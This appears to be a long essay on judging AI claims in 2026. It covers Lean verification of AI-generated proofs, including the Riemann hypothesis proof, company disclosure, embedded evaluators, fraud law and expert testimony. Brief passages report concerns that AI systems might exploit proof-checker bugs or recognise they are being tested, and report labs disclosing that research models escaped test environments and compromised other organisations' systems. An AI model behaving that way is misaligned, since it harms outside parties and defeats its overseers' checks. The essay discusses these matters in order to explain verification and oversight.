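Mathematicians rarely wrote formal proofs before 2026 because it took too long. A formal proof is usually much longer than the ordinary version, and the ratio of their lengths is called the de Bruijn factor (Computational Complexity, 2026). Hales led the effort to formalise his own proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. That effort took about 20 years of human labour. Once AI could translate ordinary proofs into formal ones, a company could offer a checkable proof with its announcement.

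### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts on 372 problems, all written by an unreleased model. Fewer than half of the manuscripts came with any Lean code.

TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems. OpenAI reported results on 372 of them, or about 9%, and some of those were partial progress. The roughly 3,600 failures don't weaken any valid proof, but they matter a lot when judging the model. A reader who saw only the successes might think it could solve almost any problem. A 9% rate is still impressive for problems that mathematicians had left open, but it depends on how OpenAI chose them, because some open problems are much harder than others.

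OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. None of the three had Lean code. That only three of the 722 were withdrawn was weak evidence that the rest were sound, because nobody could have read most of them carefully in two days. By 8 October OpenAI had also revised more than a dozen manuscripts, according to Signal Desk's *‘Pure insanity’* (2026), which summarises a report in The Verge.

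Outsiders could not run the model that produced OpenAI's mathematics manuscripts. *OpenAI Releases 722 AI Math Manuscripts, Warns of Errors* (Chen, 2026) reports that the model had no confirmed release date, and that OpenAI said each result took computation equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Without the model, a mathematician could check a published proof but couldn't confirm that figure, measure how often the model failed, or try it on a new problem.

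### What a reader still has to check

*…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on mathematician Kevin Buzzard's Xena blog, sets out four questions a reader should ask before accepting the common claim that a result must be right because someone checked it in Lean. The post stresses that nobody had yet answered all four for many of OpenAI's October papers, although the writer had no reason to expect any to fail.

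The first is whether the statement in the Lean code is the theorem in the paper. Buzzard gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right at first glance:

For all natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, if *n* ≥ 3 then *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> ≠ *c*<sup>*n*</sup>.

Natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0<sup>3</sup> + 0<sup>3</sup> = 0<sup>3</sup>, so this statement is false. Lean will accept the statement, but not any proof of it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because Lean will accept a correct proof of it. For example, *Takeuchi Model* (2026) presents a Lean-checked proof about two numbers that add up to 1 and claims that it corresponds to the Riemann hypothesis. The proof may well be valid, but it does not prove the hypothesis.

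An expert can usually spot such problems in a short statement, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. Its statement in Lean depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the most difficult ones. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it. That is good evidence against a mistake that would make the statement false, but much weaker evidence against one that would make it too easy to prove.

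Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, Xena found that about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main theorem, and Buzzard's impression is that the company published before it had finished. Still, anyone who assumed that a paper's main theorem had been checked because it came with Lean code would have been wrong about roughly one theorem in eight. Readers could easily make that mistake from Signal Desk's summary, in which OpenAI said it had formalised 300 "top-line results".

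The reader also has to check whether the code compiles, meaning that Lean can process all of it without errors. This can require a very powerful computer. When Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at its Fermat proof, his own machine ran out of memory. He told the company he could make no claims about the proof until he had seen it compile, and Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

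Compiling does not by itself show that a formalisation proves the intended theorem. Logan (2025) told a Lean discussion forum in April that he had a formalisation of the Riemann hypothesis that "compiles fully". He added that he wasn't claiming anything final, and the hypothesis remained open.

Code that compiles can still rely on improper axioms, which are statements Lean accepts without proof. An author could add the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom and then "prove" it in one line. This is easy to catch, because Lean can list every axiom behind a theorem, and ordinary mathematics needs only three standard ones. Code can also redefine a familiar term so that the theorem doesn't mean what it appears to mean. To guard against this, checkers write the intended statement in a separate file that uses only Mathlib, then run a program to compare it with what the code proved.

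Finally, the kernel may have a bug that lets it accept a false proof. Breitner (2026) reports in *Riemann con leche* that people found several such bugs in Lean and other proof checkers in 2026, after AI had become good at finding them. Some worried that an AI system told to prove a theorem would exploit a bug instead. Breitner had never seen one do so unless someone asked it to. The usual precaution is to run several checkers written by different people, since they probably don't share the same bug. Breitner also wrote a checker, con-leche, that comes with a proof that it can never accept a false theorem, assuming that ordinary set theory is consistent.

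A non-specialist can do some of the checking. McBurnett ran all the Lean proofs from OpenAI's October release and confirmed that they were internally consistent, though he did not claim to have "understood any of them" (*After the heroes*, 2026). This check could not have shown him which proofs left out the main theorem.

### Complaints about the release

The day after the release, the Association for Human Mathematics (AHM, 2026) wrote that mathematicians had not asked for this work. It said that OpenAI had claimed legitimacy from an advisory group on mathematics and AI, even though the group's first advice was that AI companies should not test advanced problems on internal models. The association called the release "not a demonstration of scholarship, but a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with OpenAI.

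OpenAI said its purpose was "to push the frontier of human knowledge and enable further progress in mathematics". It warned readers that results without Lean proofs might contain errors, and it announced its withdrawals publicly. Futurism summed up Sam Altman's reply to the critics in the headline "The Math Slop Won't Stop", though the wording appears to be the outlet's rather than Altman's (linked in Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Anthropic Mathematician Claims He’s Solved the Riemann Hypothesis Using Claude*).

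The two sides were mostly arguing about different things. The association objected mainly to how OpenAI had behaved and to a view of mathematics that leaves out human understanding. That objection would stand even if every proof were correct, and it is not evidence that the proofs are wrong. OpenAI warned about errors but did not address the work of finding them, which Signal Desk says fell on everyone else. A specialist might need weeks to check a result that the company could produce with a few hours of computing. OpenAI could have reduced that work by finishing the Lean proofs before publishing.

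### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's AI model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had proposed it in 1859. It concerns the zeta function, which begins as the sum

ζ(*s*) = 1 + 1/2<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/3<sup>*s*</sup> + 1/4<sup>*s*</sup> + …

The input *s* is a complex number, which has a real part and an imaginary part. The sum has a definite value only when the real part is greater than 1, but mathematicians have a standard way to extend the function to every other *s* except 1. The extended function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that at every other zero the real part of *s* is 1/2. If this is true, the number of primes up to any given number stays as close as possible to its expected value.

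Sceptics had good reasons to doubt the announcement that Claude and Levent Alpöge had proved the Riemann hypothesis. People claim to have proved it every year and are almost always wrong (Maier, 2026, *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines*). In August, Howlett had reported that Claude had made progress only on a related problem (*No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem*). Forecasters on the website Metaculus expected a proof around 2035, and in July they had expected one in the 2040s, though many of them don't update their forecasts regularly (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge also hadn't written a paper and had released only 17 million lines of Lean code.

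With the code, nobody had to rely on these clues for long. The next day, the people who maintain Lean and its library certified in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". They went through Buzzard's four questions. Andrew Sutherland of MIT published detailed results of his own checks, including one on axioms.

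| What could be wrong | What the checkers found |
|---|---|
| The statement | Alpöge had proved Mathlib's own version, which experts in Lean and number theory had vetted |
| Compilation | Sutherland compiled all 175,187 files without an error, and dozens of people reported the same outcome |
| A hidden change of meaning | Two independent tools matched the theorem in the code to Mathlib's statement |
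| Extra axioms | The proof uses only the three standard ones |
| A bug in the checker | Lean's kernel and several independent checkers, in different programming languages, accepted the proof |

The formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis was unusually easy to trust. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described its inclusion in Mathlib sixteen months before the proof appeared, so nobody could have adjusted it to suit Alpöge's argument. On announcement day, Yates warned in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (2026) that experts would still have to examine what Lean had proved. That examination took very little time because experts had already done most of it.

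In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) discloses that he ran his checks with Claude Code, Anthropic's own programming tool. This would be a concern if nobody else had checked the proof, but others produced an identical copy of the raw proof from the code, and Sutherland posted the files and instructions so that anyone could repeat the work. The fastest check needs about 50 gigabytes of memory and took under four minutes on a large machine. A hasty reader might have mistaken one result he recorded for a rejection of the proof. Older versions of two checkers could not process the proof because they didn't support one of its constructions.

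The Straits Times' *Anthropic researcher says AI chatbot Claude solved math’s greatest riddle* (2026) reported that nobody had independently verified the proof, about an hour after an independent checker had accepted all of it on Sutherland's machine. The reporters couldn't have been expected to know this, because Sutherland may not yet have posted the result.

Mowshowitz also mentions a 940-page manuscript on the same problem by Alessandro Maria Masullo, who was working on a different possible proof. Masullo announced it in a hurry that day and said it was far from ready. People could read it, unlike Alpöge's code, but specialists might need months to decide whether it was right. McBurnett quotes Buzzard as saying of Alpöge's proof that "we don't even know why the theorem is true".

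### Who proved it

The certificate is excellent evidence that the Riemann hypothesis is true, but it doesn't show how much of the work Claude did. A checker receives the same file whether a person, an AI system or both wrote it. The community's statement congratulates Alpöge and doesn't mention AI.

Headlines differed on who had solved the problem. The Straits Times credited the chatbot, while Associated Press' *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) credited a person who had the help of AI. Simon forecast in 1957 that a computer would discover and prove an important theorem, and whether the proof fulfils that forecast depends on which account is closer to the truth.

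Alpöge's account supports both to some extent. In the passages Mowshowitz quotes, he says he used an analogy with a simpler problem to guide the work towards the right setting, and that Claude then "far outpaced me near the finish line". He had reasons to emphasise either contribution, since he works for the company that sells Claude and had hoped since he was a student to solve the problem himself. His timeline starts with an idea from OpenAI's October release, so part of the credit may belong to a rival's model.

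Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, accepts the result as genuinely amazing but objects that many people wrongly thought AI had done it alone. He is right, and Alpöge's account of months of joint work supports him. Marcus adds that, as far as he can tell, current AI could not have done it without a person. The fact that a talented mathematician helped doesn't establish this, because nobody has reported what happens when Claude works on the problem without Alpöge. Full records of the collaboration would help to settle the question, as would letting other mathematicians use the same model on comparable problems with less guidance.

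Credit for the Navier–Stokes result is also in dispute, according to Harrison Dupré, even though OpenAI released a Lean proof with it.

Even when a theorem is right, simple claims about how its proof came about can be wrong. Alpöge wrote that the ordinary-language version of his argument ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Marcus and others repeated the figure. Three days later, Alpöge said it had been a joke (Landymore, 2026, *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). The real length was about 60,000 pages. Outsiders couldn't have checked either number because he hadn't released the document.

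## What AI companies disclose and who may inspect them

Outsiders can check a theorem that has a Lean proof without trusting the company that produced it. For most other questions about an AI model, such as what data it was trained on or how it behaved before release, they depend on what the company publishes and on the few people to whom it grants access.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

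The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an annual attempt by university researchers to measure how much companies publish about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information, such as a company's main sources of training data or the energy it used, and a company gets a point if it discloses that information in enough detail. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, and the researchers gathered the information for the other six.

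The Foundation Model Transparency Index scores AI companies out of 100 on how much they disclose. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, close to the 37 in the first edition in 2023. In 2025, IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta were among the seven companies in the middle group, which averaged 36.

Part of the fall comes from changes to the index. The 2025 edition had new indicators and added companies that disclose little, such as xAI. Six returning companies also lost points, from 2 for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, but they were also scored on the new indicators. The clearest evidence of a real decline is that some companies stopped disclosing information they used to publish. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed the computation and energy used for its model in 2024 but not in 2025.

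The index measures how much a company discloses, so a high score doesn't mean its models are good or its claims are true. The index's most useful finding for judging benchmark scores is that no company adequately reports how far its training data overlaps with the tests it uses, so contamination is hard to rule out. Companies publish many test results, but often with too little detail for others to reproduce them.

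Companies also disclose very little about how much computation they use to train their models, so outsiders have to estimate it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that public estimates for the Claude models had typically been too high. He said the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Outsiders can't check this claim either. If he is right, people who judged Anthropic's progress by those estimates gave too much credit to hardware and too little to better methods. The error could also affect legislation, because California's 2025 law on advanced AI uses 10<sup>26</sup> operations as its threshold.

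### Testing from the outside

Outsiders can also pay for access to a model and test it themselves, as Epoch did with the released version of o3, but the company's terms of service may discourage them. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined the terms of nine companies that sell access to their models. Six explicitly restricted benchmarking or banned competitive uses in ways that might deter testers. A ban on building a rival product doesn't necessarily forbid publishing a test score, but a university laboratory that also trains models may not want to defend that distinction in court.

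Companies can also enforce their rules without going to court. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reviewed seven companies' policies and noted that testers need accounts, which the companies can restrict. Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbour to protect people who run benchmarks in the public interest.

Even a tester with permission may not be testing the model that the company described. A company can change a model's safety filters or hidden instructions, or send some requests to a different model, without changing the name that customers see. DeepSeek has replaced the model behind the name deepseek-chat several times since May 2024. It publicly recorded at least one of these changes, but Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies they studied published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model on sale was the one in its safety documents.

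If a tester gets a lower score than the company reported, it is hard to tell whether the company exaggerated or has since changed the model. The study shows that companies could make such changes without outsiders noticing, but not how often they do.

### The case for secrecy

Companies have good reasons to keep some things private. A training method may be expensive to develop but cheap to copy. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, warns that outside access can endanger trade secrets and the controls that prevent misuse. Such access can also expose personal information, since a test for bias in lending might need real loan applications. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) similarly says that some safety research would be useful to malicious people.

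Secrecy can also protect the tests themselves. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) uses the term *mutual privacy* to mean that the company keeps its model private and the evaluator keeps its own work private. OpenAI's access to the FrontierMath problems showed why the evaluator's privacy matters.

Some developers add that publishing their methods would speed up less careful rivals. This is a serious argument if advanced AI is dangerous, but it also suits a company that wants to protect its profits, and outsiders can't tell which motive is behind the secrecy. The argument is a much stronger reason to withhold how a model was built than how well it works. Competitors would learn little from the number of problems a model failed to solve, but readers need that number to interpret its successes.

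Safe Superintelligence discloses less than most AI companies, publishing almost nothing about its research. Ilya Sutskever, previously OpenAI's chief scientist, founded it in June 2024 with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. Its launch statement said its only product would be a safe superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than people. Having no other products was meant to protect its work from short-term commercial pressure.

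That explains the lack of products better than the lack of papers. In 2023, while still at OpenAI, Sutskever gave a more direct reason for not publishing. He told The Verge that the company had been wrong to share its research openly, citing competition, and predicted that the danger of giving everyone very powerful AI would later become a stronger reason. In a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he declined to explain one of his technical ideas, but said he now put more weight on releasing AI gradually so that people could see what it was like.

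By April 2025 investors had valued Safe Superintelligence at about $32 billion. The investors may have had private information, but other outsiders could judge the company only by its founders' reputations. It had made few claims that could turn out to be false. As with Cyc, that made the company hard to criticise but gave nobody a reason to think it was succeeding.

### Evaluators inside the companies

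One compromise is for developers to give confidential access to third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test or inspect their systems. Until recently these evaluators often saw only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a model can cause harm while the company is still using it internally. The risk also depends on how well the company monitors its models, which testing the model alone can't reveal. And some models may recognise that they are being tested.

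Events in 2026 strengthened this argument. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a commentary in Science, Holz notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed cases in which research models got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. He credits the companies for reporting this but points out that no outsider could have discovered or verified it.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had started giving "employee-like access" to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and can use internal tools much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in certain predefined categories, and it decides what belongs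 in those categories.

Sam Altman promised in September that OpenAI would offer the same kind of access. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the pilot appeared much more restrictive than what Altman had promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it.

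Companies have also promised the American government that they will work with outside auditors or evaluators. They made this pledge in the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement they signed in September. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire auditors by the end of the year.

| Arrangement | What the inspectors see | Who may redact | What the public gets |
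|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal tools and information, much as Anthropic's own risk assessors do | Anthropic, within set categories | METR's findings, with a note of important redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, four months | Selected models, training data and records of suspicious behaviour | OpenAI may request removal of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | Two reports, including their limitations |
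| Transluce at OpenAI, six weeks | A handful of models and selected internal tests | OpenAI may request removal of non-public information | One report, covering released models only |
| METR at OpenAI | Records and intermediate versions from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI, for confidential information | METR's findings, possibly after a delay |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | The internal workings of models | OpenAI, for confidential information | Some findings as the work progresses |
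| Auditors promised to the White House | Not yet clear | Not yet clear | Not yet clear |

OpenAI selected the reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for good results), and METR can set its own priorities within it. This gives METR more freedom than a fixed list of tests would, but a company that chooses the run also decides which problems METR can find.

Transluce's agreement has a more serious limit. Its staff will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but they can't publish results about it. The full report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The report may improve OpenAI's decisions, but it won't help the public judge claims about unreleased systems, such as the executives' forecast of an internal AGI by the end of 2026.

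Under Apollo's agreement with OpenAI, as quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. This protects readers from unverified gossip, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence from the people best placed to contradict it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement.

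OpenAI describes its own researchers as the main audience for Goodfire's findings, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. He welcomes the pilot overall because OpenAI ran it voluntarily, but concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's commitment.

The White House auditors are the hardest to assess. The companies are supposed to hire them by 31 December, but minimum standards for the companies' internal controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may start work without knowing what standard to apply.

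### Access and evidence

Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) offers a good test of these arrangements in its title. An evaluator may learn a great deal inside a company, but the public benefits only if the evaluator can publish the findings and enough of the supporting evidence.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). It used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

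METR opens its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by disclosing that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from this report, a broader right than the one it described in October. METR was free to share its main conclusions, and it listed the important kinds of evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. Readers know roughly what is missing but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions. METR warned that much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations.

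The published parts are still useful. Bot Mutiny reports that progress on Anthropic's version of a combined benchmark index was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but only 1.4 times when METR included models from other developers. The gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case part of the apparent acceleration isn't real, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. Readers can therefore see that the headline figure depends on a debatable choice. They couldn't have seen this if METR had published only "about twice as fast".

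In November, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White (2026), the head of Anthropic's UK office, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report, because the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers. She accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Fear of competitors is a weaker reason for refusing a committee than for refusing the public, since members of parliament don't build AI models and can take evidence in private. Sharing the report with them would still make a leak more likely.

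The ALPAC committee published its ratings and cost figures in 1966, so critics could find faults in its report without trusting its members. METR's report is more like expert testimony, because outsiders have to trust METR on the points that Anthropic removed. It is still better evidence than Anthropic's own statement, since METR had access, relevant skills and less reason to flatter the company.

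Access doesn't guarantee a good test, either. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, told a conference in October that evaluators need the right expertise and that inconsistent methods make their results hard to compare. EconoTimes reports that she also warned against testing a model without its harness. Reproducing a result may require the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which most leading companies keep secret.

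Transluce will describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that the standard has large loopholes on independence. Its check on employment misses people who recently worked for the company being evaluated or have a job offer pending there. The standard also can't stop an evaluator from going easy on a company in the hope of being invited back.

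These weaknesses are real and could compromise an evaluator, but they aren't evidence that any evaluator has been compromised. OpenAI's rules for its pilot include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, which may address some of them. There is also some evidence against the worry that evaluators will soften their findings to keep their access. In May 2026, METR published a review which found that the part of an Anthropic risk report on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion (METR, 2026). Anthropic gave METR deeper access a few months later. One example can't show that evaluators never soften their findings, but it does show that an evaluator can criticise a company without ending the relationship.

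### Penalties for false claims

A company that lies to investors about its AI can face legal action. American law forbids false or misleading statements about important facts when someone sells shares, including shares in a private company.

In April 2025 federal prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder of the shopping app Nate, with fraud. He had raised more than $40 million by telling investors that Nate used AI to complete purchases. According to the charges, the app automated effectively none of them, and hundreds of contractors in the Philippines did the work by hand. Prosecutors said Saniger hid this from investors and most of his staff. The news site The Information had reported in 2022 that Nate relied heavily on human workers, but the charges came only after the company had run out of money.

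In the second case, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, said in March 2024 that the investment adviser Delphia had falsely claimed to use its clients' data and machine learning to choose investments. Delphia paid a smaller penalty, $225,000, to settle the case without admitting or denying the findings.

Both cases were about what a system was actually doing, which investigators could establish from records and witnesses without having to settle what AI can do in general. The law therefore deters companies reasonably well from inventing capabilities, although enforcement usually comes after people have lost money. It is less useful against a benchmark score that is accurate but makes a system look better than it is.

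It is much harder to punish a company for a forecast, because an honest forecast can turn out to be wrong. A 1995 law protects public companies from many shareholder lawsuits over forecasts. A company is generally safe if it labels the statement as a forecast and gives meaningful warnings about what could go wrong. Even without such warnings, shareholders have to show that the speaker knew the forecast was false. The protection doesn't apply to companies that haven't gone public, statements made in an initial public offering, or cases brought by the SEC.

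Private AI companies therefore can't rely on that law, but suing them over a forecast is still difficult. The person suing generally has to show that the speaker didn't believe the forecast, or that it implied something false about the present. If OpenAI misses its 2028 target for an AI researcher, the failure alone won't prove that Altman was lying. A claim to have reached AGI would also be hard for a court to judge, because there is no agreed test for AGI.

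This leniency has a sensible reason. If every missed forecast could lead to a ruinous lawsuit, companies would stop making forecasts, and investors would lose some useful information along with the hype. But the leniency also lets speakers make bold predictions at little legal risk, as long as they keep them separate from claims about what their systems already do.

The law can also favour silence over partial disclosure. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that, under part of the SEC's main anti-fraud rule, investors can sue a company over an omission only if it makes the company's other statements misleading, not if the company says nothing on the subject. A company that publishes a benchmark score without mentioning an important condition therefore takes a legal risk that it could have avoided by publishing no score.

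## How far experts and the past record can guide a non-specialist

Few people will compile a Lean proof or read an evaluator's report. Most people rely on experts or on what they remember of earlier AI claims. Both can help a lot in judging some claims, but they are poor guides to when AGI will arrive.

### Choosing between experts who disagree

In *Experts*, the philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001) asked how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who disagree. He assumed that the novice can't become an expert in time and has no opinions on the subject worth relying on. He listed five sources of evidence: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, other experts' appraisals of them, their interests and biases, and their track records.

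Novices can seldom judge a technical argument directly, because they can't check most of its premises. But they can notice when one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't, and Goldman counts this as modest evidence that the first has greater expertise. John Pierce did well by this standard in 1961, when he answered John McCarthy point by point. Fluency is weaker evidence, since a smooth speaker may just be a practised debater. In AI, the two sides often don't debate. A company publishes a launch post and a critic publishes a newsletter, so an objection may go unanswered only because the company ignored it.

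Agreement among experts is worth less than it seems if they aren't independent. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. A thousand followers add nothing to the guru's own opinion. A second expert's agreement is extra evidence only if:

P(second agrees | first believes it and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it and it is false)

Independent programs that check a mathematical proof meet this condition if each could reject a false proof that another had accepted. AI researchers who all believe a model is good because they saw the same benchmark score may not meet it. If the score is inflated, they will all be wrong.

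Other experts award degrees, prizes and senior posts mostly for skill at research, not at forecasting. Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, cite studies showing that experts judge best when they repeat a task and quickly learn whether they were right. People who forecast AGI get almost no such feedback. Mizrahi, in *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, argues more generally that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly better than novices'. This is a reason to discount an expert's predicted date for AGI, but not an expert's opinion on whether a proof is valid.

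Outsiders who trust the same very eminent expert can come away sceptical or enthusiastic about AI, depending on which of the expert's remarks they read. Claude Shannon was cautious about AI at the 1961 MIT panel. In the same year, according to *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (Mitchell, 2021), he confidently expected something close to a science-fiction robot within 10 or 15 years.

Outsiders can often discover an expert's interests more easily than they can judge the expert's knowledge. Goldman cites a review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. He advises novices to trust the expert with no apparent bias, other things being equal. AI may have no such expert, because the people who know the leading models best usually work for the companies that sell them, and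 a well-known critic also has a reputation to protect. Agreement among experts and their credentials also become much less useful as evidence if people throughout the field exaggerate to attract money.

One way round this is to give extra weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. Gary Marcus has criticised the AI industry for years, so his acceptance of the Riemann proof as genuine was more informative than praise from an Anthropic employee. Likewise, Andrew Norden's private warning that a rigorous study of Watson could be embarrassing was more informative than his public defence of Watson.

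Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence. Only an astronomer can predict a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day can see whether the prediction was right. After enough correct predictions, a novice who has learned no astronomy can infer that astronomers know something. Elon Musk's predicted dates for robotaxis were easy to check in the same way.

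Predictions about AGI are hard to check because people may still disagree about whether they came true after the date has passed. In 2008 Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, predicted that human-level AI would be "passed in the mid-2020s" (quoted in Mitchell). The mid-2020s have come, and whether Legg was right depends on which definition of AGI one accepts.

People who forecast many smaller events build up a record faster. Scott Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* describes an analysis of 1,373 yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, 56 of them about AI. The site's combined forecasts beat a simple statistical rule on both groups, but their advantage was about 30% smaller on the AI questions. AI may be harder to forecast, or the site may just have chosen harder questions about it.

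### Words that assume the result

In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, Drew McDermott (1976), who later chaired the panel on the "AI Winter", complained that his colleagues gave their programs names that were "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who labels the main part of a program "UNDERSTAND" has assumed what he needs to show, and may mislead himself as well as others. McDermott suggested calling it "G0034" instead and seeing whether anybody still believed it understood anything.

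Ireson-Paine summarises another of the paper's targets, a researcher who has found the faults in version I of a program and behaves as if version II were already written. Many claims that a project is on the path to AGI have the same weakness, because researchers can know what is missing without knowing how to build it.

A non-specialist can use McDermott's renaming test on a press release. OpenAI's "research intern" becomes "a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction", which is close to the company's own explanation. The longer description is still impressive, but unlike "intern", it doesn't suggest that the system will naturally grow into a senior researcher.

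Mitchell found the same problem in the names of benchmarks. Machines outscored people on a test called the General Language Understanding Evaluation, and a headline said a Microsoft model had "outperformed humans in natural-language understanding". But the test covered only a narrow part of understanding, and a system could score well on many such benchmarks by exploiting accidental patterns in the questions.

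Sceptics use loaded words as well. Landgrebe and Smith repeatedly call what a model has learned from data its "configuration". The word makes the model's abilities sound like settings that somebody typed in, and using it prejudges whether the model has learned anything.

Wishful naming is one of four fallacies that Mitchell blames for overconfidence about AI. The others concern intelligence itself:

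- **Treating narrow success as a step towards general intelligence.** People said this about Deep Blue and Watson. Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.
- **Assuming that what is easy for people is easy for machines.** Walking through a crowd takes people little thought but is very hard for a robot, while difficult mathematics has often been easier to automate.
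- **Assuming that intelligence is all in the brain.** Newell and Simon thought that a system manipulating symbols had everything it needed for general intelligence. Mitchell doubts that intelligence can be separated from the body so neatly.

These are good reasons not to infer AGI from one impressive result, but they don't show that progress will be slow. Mitchell wrote in mid-2021 that conversational companions had proved much harder to build than many people expected, and ChatGPT came out the following year. ChatGPT's successors also weaken the comparison with Deep Blue, which could only play chess. The same language model can translate, write programs and prove theorems, so success at one task is now better evidence of ability at others than it was in 1997. The doubt about disembodied intelligence still matters for robots, but less for mathematics, where systems without bodies are proving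 new theorems.

### The argument from past failure

Many people dismiss claims about AGI with an argument that goes roughly like this:

1. Since the 1950s, AI researchers have forecast that machines would match human intelligence by various dates.
2. Every such forecast whose date has passed was wrong.
3. Today's forecasts are of the same kind.
4. So today's forecasts are probably wrong too.

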